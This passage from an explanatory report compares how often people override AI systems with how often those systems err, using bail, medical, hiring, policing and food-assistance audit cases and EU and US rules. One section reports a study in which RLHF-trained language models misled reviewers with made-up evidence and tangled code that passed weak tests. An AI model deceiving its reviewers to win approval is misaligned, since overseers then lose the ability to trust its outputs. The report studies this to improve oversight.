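The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, for example, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed from releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores instead. This comparison separates a judge's skill at assessing risk from their strictness. A judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is risky, but prefers to release fewer people, will do as well as the algorithm.

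On average, the misconduct rate under the judges' decisions was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm's. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, and for defendants who looked similar in the data. Ranking judges by override rate would therefore have told a court almost nothing about whose overrides to trust. The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. The worse judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

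The exact shares depend on extrapolating from lenient judges to strict ones. Without assumptions about the detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The researchers got similar results with several methods of extrapolation, including one that extrapolated less, so the general conclusion seems fairly secure.

Angelova and colleagues' finding doesn't contradict the Dane County trial, which counted unnecessary cash bail as an error. They held the release rate fixed and examined only whether judges had chosen the right people to release.

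Judges' override rates can also change for reasons unrelated to the algorithm's accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for reelection were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their normal behavior shortly afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed throughout. Someone who saw only the override rate might have thought the algorithm had briefly improved.

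One reason may be that judges expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if an algorithm recommended it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without recommendations and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. If judges do follow recommendations to avoid blame, some agreement with an AI is self-protection and is little evidence of whether the judge thinks the AI is right.

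### Doctors who rejected a diagnosis that was usually right

Even skilled people can also be wrong in most of their overrides. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors at a Seoul hospital diagnose 100 images of eardrums. Three months later, the doctors diagnosed the same images again, this time with an AI's prediction shown. The table covers the 499 assessments in which a doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's.

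| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First diagnosis differed from the AI's | 76 | 187 | 236 | 499 |
| Accepted the AI's diagnosis | 50 | 157 | 188 | 395 |
| Right after accepting | 48 (96.0%) | 152 (96.8%) | 179 (95.2%) | 379 (95.9%) |
| Rejected the AI's diagnosis | 26 | 30 | 48 | 104 |
| Right after rejecting | 11 (42.3%) | 14 (46.7%) | 8 (16.7%) | 33 (31.7%) |

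Doctors who rejected the AI's diagnosis were right less than a third of the time, but the AI was right on 95 of the 100 images, so there were few errors to find. The published counts imply that the AI was wrong in 51 to 56 of the 499 disagreements, and that doctors rejected its diagnosis in 35 to 40 of those. In these disagreements, doctors rejected about 70% of the AI's wrong diagnoses and about 15% of its correct ones. More than one in three of the diagnoses they rejected were wrong, compared with about one in ten if they had chosen which to reject at random.

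The share of overrides that are justified therefore depends heavily on the AI's error rate. In the Seoul emergency department, most alerts were irrelevant, so nearly all overrides were justified. The share falls as an AI improves, even if reviewers remain equally skilled. Initially, 82% of the insurer's overrides are justified. If the AI were wrong on only 1% of drafts, and staff still caught 80% of errors and overrode 1% of correct drafts, only 45% would be. A manager who saw this drop might wrongly blame the staff.

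The doctors' overrides still lowered their accuracy. Across all 1,300 assessments, doctors were right 64% of the time without the AI and 90% with it, but the AI alone was right 95% of the time. Junior residents might have done better by always following it.

The study has several weaknesses. All the doctors worked without the AI first, so some of the improvement could come from learning or from remembering the images. In 33 assessments, a doctor whose correct first diagnosis matched the AI's gave a wrong one the second time, which suggests a fair amount of random variation. The researchers kept only images on which two experts had independently agreed, so the hardest cases are missing. The median doctor spent three seconds on each image, with or without the AI. The comparison between levels of experience is especially uncertain because the professors' figures come from only three people.

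### Recruiters who gained nothing from a better AI

The AI error rate and the override rate can both fall without the final decisions improving. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which applicants for a software job to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from real people who had taken an international skills test, so their scores provided an independent standard. Dell'Acqua randomly gave some recruiters an AI that was right about 75% of the time and others one that was right about 85%, and told them how accurate it was. Other groups had a perfect AI or none.

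| | Less accurate AI | More accurate AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI error rate (e) | 25% | 15% |
| Override rate (O) | about 47% | about 26% |
| Final decisions that were right | about 75% | about 74% |
| Time per application | about 30 seconds | about 19 seconds |

The third row shows that final decisions were no better with the better AI, even though it made fewer errors and people responded by overriding it less. Recruiters without any AI were right 72% of the time, so the better AI, which was right 85% of the time by itself, helped them very little. A manager who saw only the top two rows could wrongly conclude that it had improved decisions.

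Because these were yes-or-no decisions, the first three rows also imply a catch rate of about 95% for the less accurate AI and 52% for the more accurate one. These figures are rough because they come from regression estimates, and 95% is hard to believe for people who were right only 72% of the time unaided. But they fit the difference in time spent. Recruiters with the more accurate AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while those with the less accurate AI spent about 50% longer.

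Dell'Acqua concludes that the better AI made recruiters less accurate, but the evidence for that is weak. The one-point difference in the share of right decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52), and the difference approaches significance (p = 0.06) only on a ten-point scale that also counts how confident recruiters were. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that recruiters gained little from the better AI. Judging by the reported p-value, it is unlikely to have raised their accuracy by more than about 2 points, although it was 10 points better than the other AI.

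The experiment compared different people rather than following the same people over time, and each worked for only about an hour. Recruiters might eventually learn when to trust the better AI, though they did have practice, with feedback on their first 12 decisions. Experienced recruiters did better than novices with the less accurate AI but worse with the more accurate AI and the perfect one, apparently because they were more inclined to use their own judgment whether or not it helped.

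### Errors that became more convincing

Reviewers can also approve more wrong answers while putting in as much effort as before. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, and a model might earn high ratings by being persuasive instead of correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF. Reviewers had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage and ten minutes to check a program. The independent standard for passages was an answer key from people with no time limit, and for programs it was a full set of tests.

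| | Rise in overall approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, trained on ratings for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, trained on general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed, so better answers explain almost none of the extra approval. For programs, the share of wrong outputs that people caught fell from 70.4% to 52.1%. Wen and colleagues calculated the rates for wrong outputs using only questions that the model got wrong both times, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the result.

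The reviewers tried at least as hard with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the passages both times. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's faulty programs often passed those tests, and their tangled structure made them hard to check by reading. Its wrong answers about the passages contained more consistent arguments and made-up evidence that people found more believable.

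Later work has cast doubt on the cause. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found what they describe as major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and unusually likely to reward tricks. They fixed the bugs in one of the three experiments, reran it and found no support for the original claim. Wen has defended the setup as realistic, according to a commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, an online discussion of the critique.

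The training to write programs does seem to have encouraged cheating, because it rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because their reviewers also relied on a few simple tests. Even so, Chandna and colleagues say they don't dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

Their criticism is mainly about how the models came to produce misleading outputs. The people who reviewed those outputs still approved many more wrong answers while working at least as hard. So the experiment remains useful evidence that a catch rate can fall because errors have become harder to spot, but it's now poor evidence that ordinary training makes this happen.

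The distinction matters to an organization that trains or tunes its own AI on its reviewers' approvals. If the insurer did this, it would expect overrides to fall whether the AI learned to write correct drafts or just drafts that staff approve. To estimate e, it would need auditors to check drafts from cases kept out of the tuning against facts that the draft can't influence, such as the wording of the policy.

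### Risk scores that Spanish police rarely changed

For Spain's VioGén system, the published figures on overrides and outcomes don't show how often police override the software compared with how often it is wrong, though they may seem to. When a woman reports domestic violence, police ask her questions, and the software rates her risk of further abuse from none to extreme. The rating helps determine how much protection she gets. Officers can change the rating, but they accept it about 95% of the time, according to officials cited in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

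AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces that figure to a 2014 study, and it appears again in Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit that began in 2021. Officers may have overridden 5% of ratings throughout, or people may have kept repeating the 2014 result, so the three reports of 95% can't be treated as three measurements of a trend.

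About 8% of the women whom the software rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, reported further harm. As with loan defaults, some harm is to be expected even if the software estimates every risk correctly, so comparing the 8% with the 5% override rate doesn't show that officers are missing errors. The true share of women harmed is higher, because many victims don't report further abuse. Police also give more protection to women with higher ratings, which may prevent some attacks and make those ratings look too pessimistic.

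The killings are also hard to interpret. A judicial review covered 98 women whose current or former partner had killed them after a VioGén assessment, and the software had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. Whether those ratings were informative depends on how many of all the women assessed received them. If 85% did, their risk of being killed would have been less than a quarter of the other women's, and the ratings would be informative, but if only 40% did, their risk would have been higher than the other women's, and the ratings would be misleading.

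None of this rules out rubber-stamping by the officers. Eticas reported, in findings reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that officers raise the risk rating even less often than 5% of the time when they feel overworked. If that's right, it suggests weaker review, because an officer's workload has no obvious bearing on whether the software is right about a particular woman. A better test would be to have experienced officers blindly re-review a random sample of cases. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced a major overhaul of the program in January 2025, so the older figures can serve only as a baseline.

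Eticas recommends that audits examine human oversight over time. The VioGén figures can't be used for this because they contain no independent error rate for any period. Anthropic's figures for its own staff come closer, but they cover only two dates and rely on Claude's judgment of its own success.

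## Who should measure, and what the rules require

Comparing override and error rates requires choices that affect the result, such as which cases to leave out and which verdicts to recheck. People who gain from a particular result may make those choices in their own favor, even without meaning to. An organization should therefore divide the work so that nobody whose pay or reputation depends on the rates makes these choices.

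### Dividing the work

For the insurer, the division could look like this:

| Task | Who does it | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log overrides | The software | Staff and managers can read the log but not edit it |
| Change a definition | The claims department proposes, the audit unit decides | A new definition could hide a bad quarter |
| Draw the sample | The audit unit, from the full list of AI drafts | The claims department can't hold back awkward cases |
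| Judge the cases | Auditors who don't report to the claims manager | Their careers don't depend on the result |
| Publish the rates | The audit unit, to the board and the claims department at once | Nobody can soften the figures on the way up |
| Fix individual mistakes | The claims department, with a deadline | Customers shouldn't have to wait for the trend |

The AI's vendor knows the system best and can help explain its failures. But it wants the error rate to look low, so it shouldn't choose the test cases or supply the only AI grader, which could make the same mistakes as the system. The contract should allow the insurer to run its own tests and show the results to outside auditors.

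Managers with targets for claims closed per day have a different conflict of interest. Claims close faster when staff override the AI less often, so these managers have little reason to commission an audit that might show staff missing errors. Making either the override rate or the AI's error rate a target would worsen this conflict.

Reviewers want their catch rate to look high, so they may read more carefully if they know which week the audit will cover. Auditors should therefore sample decisions that staff have already made. The insurer shouldn't use a small audit to rank individuals. Its stratified audit of 710 drafts found 200 wrong ones, which is only ten per person in a team of 20.

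Reviewers may also object more readily to some errors than to others. In 2011 guidance reproduced by the FDIC (2024), US bank regulators warned that people are less likely to challenge a model's output when it benefits them. The EDPS's TechDispatch briefing describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in which people overseeing AI recommendations on hiring and lending tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. At the insurer, wrong refusals save the company money, so staff might catch fewer of them than of wrong payments. The audit should report a separate catch rate for each type of error.

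### How US food assistance checks its own errors

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income Americans buy food. The federal government pays for the benefits, while states decide who gets them and how much. Caseworkers make these decisions, not an AI, but the audit of their work has the same structure as an audit of AI output, and it failed in ways that an AI audit could too.

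Each month, states recheck a random sample of households that receive benefits and another of households that they refused or cut off. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) then rechecks some of the same cases. In fiscal year 2011, it rechecked 20,022 of the states' 51,959 cases. USDA combines the two sets of results into an official error rate for each state, which counts overpayments and underpayments as a share of benefits.

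This works much like prediction-powered inference, with state reviewers in the role of the AI grader. Suppose 6% of a state's benefits are wrong but its reviewers report 3%. Federal reviewers with complete files would find the missing errors in their subsample, and the official rate would rise to 6%. If they found only a third of the missing errors, it would rise only to 4%.

In September 2015, the USDA's inspector general reported that both levels of review were failing. All eight states it audited had used consultants or committees to shrink or remove errors that their own reviewers had found. For example, if pay stubs showed that a household had received too much in benefits, a reviewer could collect stubs from more months, hoping the average would move closer to the caseworker's figure. One state's committee examined 53 error cases and reduced or removed the errors in 16, which cut the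 state's reported error rate from 3.45% to 2.91%.

Rechecking flagged cases is legitimate in itself because it removes false flags. But these states rechecked flagged cases to clear them and gave less scrutiny to cases that had passed, which biased the reported rate downward.

States also improperly classified some cases as incomplete, according to USDA's *Provisions To Improve the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program's Quality Control System* (2023). If the insurer's auditors likewise found 35 errors in 500 approved drafts but dropped 15 of the 35 as incomplete, the measured share of wrong drafts would fall from 7.0% to 4.1%. Federal law on improper payments now treats a case that reviewers can't resolve as an improper payment, which removes the incentive to drop it.

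From 2004, USDA had paid the states more than $220 million in bonuses for low or improved error rates and charged them almost $27 million in penalties. Agri-Pulse reported that in Wisconsin, the consultant's pay depended on the state winning a bonus.

In the seven states that hired consultants, reported error rates were on average 55% lower the year after than the year before. USDA objected that the inspector general hadn't documented other possible causes, and the inspector general replied that it had found no evidence of any. The 55% figure probably overstates the consultants' effect, because states are likely to seek help after an unusually bad year, and rates tend to fall after such a year anyway. The individual cases are better evidence, since they show reviewers reducing specific errors by methods that USDA prohibited.

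The federal check should have exposed this, but none of the 60 federal re-reviews that the inspector general examined was fully independent, because federal reviewers had accepted partial files from the states. In 27 of the 60, the state's result was unsupported, questionable or inaccurate. If the 60 were a simple random sample, the true share of flawed results would plausibly be between 32% and 58%. USDA's objection that 60 cases were less than 2% of the total is weak, because the precision of a random sample depends mostly on its size, not on the share of cases it covers.

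### What changed after the food-assistance audit

USDA reviewed all 53 state agencies in 2015 and 2016 and could validate the data from only 11, so it published no national error rate for either year. It still paid bonuses for 2015 to ten of the 11, according to USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates*. Eight states and a consulting firm later settled federal allegations that they had biased their reviews. The Justice Department announced that Florida's agency had agreed to pay $17.5 million. According to USDA OIG (2021), the methods alleged in Wisconsin included leaving verifying information out of documents that federal reviewers could see.

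Congress abolished the bonuses in 2018. A rule in the Federal Register (2021) gave federal reviewers remote access to state systems and required states to keep all case notes and correspondence with households. States must also tell USDA when they hire consultants to train reviewers, and USDA must examine the integrity of at least two states' reviews a year where practicable. These changes address the main weakness in the federal check, which was that states controlled what federal reviewers saw.

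But states still do the first review. An expert panel recommended in 1987 that federal staff take over the whole job, and the inspector general urged USDA in 2015 to consider it. In 2023, USDA proposed further changes to sampling and review that did not include a federal takeover. It later withdrew the proposal so that it could consider additional provisions (USDA's notice of withdrawal, 2025).

The national error rate was 3.2% in fiscal 2013, a record low at the time, and USDA (2026) put it at 10.62% for fiscal 2025. States may be making more errors or reporting more of the ones they make, and we can't tell which from these two figures alone. The definition of an error also changed. In 2012, USDA raised the threshold for counting an error from $25 to $50 a month, which helped lower the 2013 rate. In 2014, Congress set the threshold at $37, to rise with food costs.

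States have a new reason to understate their errors. Starting in October 2027 in most cases, a state with an error rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of its SNAP benefits itself. For a state that issues $1 billion a year, reporting 5.9% instead of 6.1% would save at least $50 million. Turman (2026) opposes delaying these charges in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, because federal taxpayers would keep paying for the errors of badly run states. That's a reasonable argument for charging states, but the larger the charge, the less USDA should rely on a state's own count.

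### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the systems. Organizations that use the systems must assign oversight to trained staff with enough authority. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), the high-risk duties were postponed and apply from December 2, 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring and credit decisions, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

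The Act, as adopted in 2024, doesn't require anyone to measure an override rate. Developers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions and collect data on its performance once it is in use. Organizations that use the system must monitor it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. But they don't have to measure its error rate on their own cases, so a company could rely on the developer's figure from other cases. A company that deleted its logs after six months also couldn't recount last year's overrides if a definition changed.

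Testers can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors, though only for the kinds of error they think to plant. Bauer is therefore too pessimistic in arguing that regulators see only procedures, such as whether someone received training, and can't directly verify whether people are able to override a system.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring the comparison. Online platforms must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated content moderation. They must also report how many complaints they received about moderation decisions and how many decisions they reversed. These reversals come after the decision has taken effect, so they don't count as overrides.

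An error rate and a reversal rate can look contradictory even when both are correct. Suppose a platform's software removes a million posts and 20,000 of the removals are wrong, an error rate of 2%. If users complain about 10,000 removals and the platform reverses 3,000 of them, the reversal rate is 30%. As with appeals in Medicare Advantage, neither rate can substitute for the other.

The largest platforms must also pay for a yearly independent audit, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. That would have ruled out an arrangement like Wisconsin's.

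### What data protection authorities ask for

EU data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement counts only if it is more than token and the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines set no minimum override rate, which is sensible because a minimum would show little.

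The catch rate and mistaken-override rate would provide better evidence. If reviewers override wrong outputs no more often than correct ones, their involvement is hard to call meaningful, whatever their formal authority.

The EDPS briefing, which doesn't offer legal interpretation, recommends regular external audits that examine how far people depend on the system. It also calls for standard measures of how well oversight detects and corrects errors. It describes a proposal to rotate auditors or limit their terms so that they don't grow too close to the organization they audit.

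### What US bank guidance kept and dropped

US regulators used to ask banks for both parts of the comparison. In their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, they asked banks to record the reasons for overrides, track how well the overrides performed, and carry out outcomes analysis, the regulators' term for outcome follow-up. A bank that tracked overrides and outcomes for the same decisions would have had an override rate and, where outcomes were visible, something close to an AI error rate.

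The regulators wrote that frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved results, often meant that the model needed revision. The passage has no similar warning about a low override rate, so a bank whose staff had stopped checking the model could have taken its few overrides as a sign that the model was working well.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. It keeps outcomes analysis but doesn't mention overrides. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists override analysis among several detailed topics that regulators cut to make the guidance shorter and more flexible, so they may not have rejected the idea itself, and banks can still analyze overrides.

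The new guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving." Banks that use such systems to draft loan decisions must decide on suitable controls as part of their general risk management. Even for the models it covers, the guidance isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticize a bank just for departing from it. They plan to ask banks for information about their use of AI, and the responses may lead to new guidance.

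SR 11-7 discussed in detail the independence of the people who check a model, including their reporting lines and pay. SR 26-2 still calls for reviewers to be independent enough to stay objective, but it puts the rigor of the review above organizational structure. The food-assistance audit partly supports this emphasis, since federal reviewers worked for a separate agency but still relied on the states' files. The audit also shows the danger of letting the organization under review produce the first set of results.

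SR 26-2 acknowledges that a bank may not get the code or training data for a vendor's model, but it still recommends monitoring and outcomes analysis. That's realistic, because a bank can measure the model's error rate by comparing its outputs with an independent standard.

### What an outside auditor should ask to see

An outside auditor needs access to approved cases above all, because missed errors can't be estimated without them. The full list could be:

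- Every AI output from each period, approved or not, so that the auditor can draw the sample.
- The complete file for each sampled case, through direct access to the system.
- The original override log, with the software version, the permission setting, and who or what made each decision.
- Every definition of an override or an error since the baseline, with the date of each change and any recounted figures.
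- The first verdict on each audited case and all later changes, with reasons, including how often someone rechecked cases that had passed and cases that had failed.
- All cases that someone dropped, replaced or left undecided.
- The results of planted cases, for both reviewers and auditors.
- Any pay, bonus or contract that depends on either rate, including the auditor's own.
- Changes that the organization made because of earlier audits.
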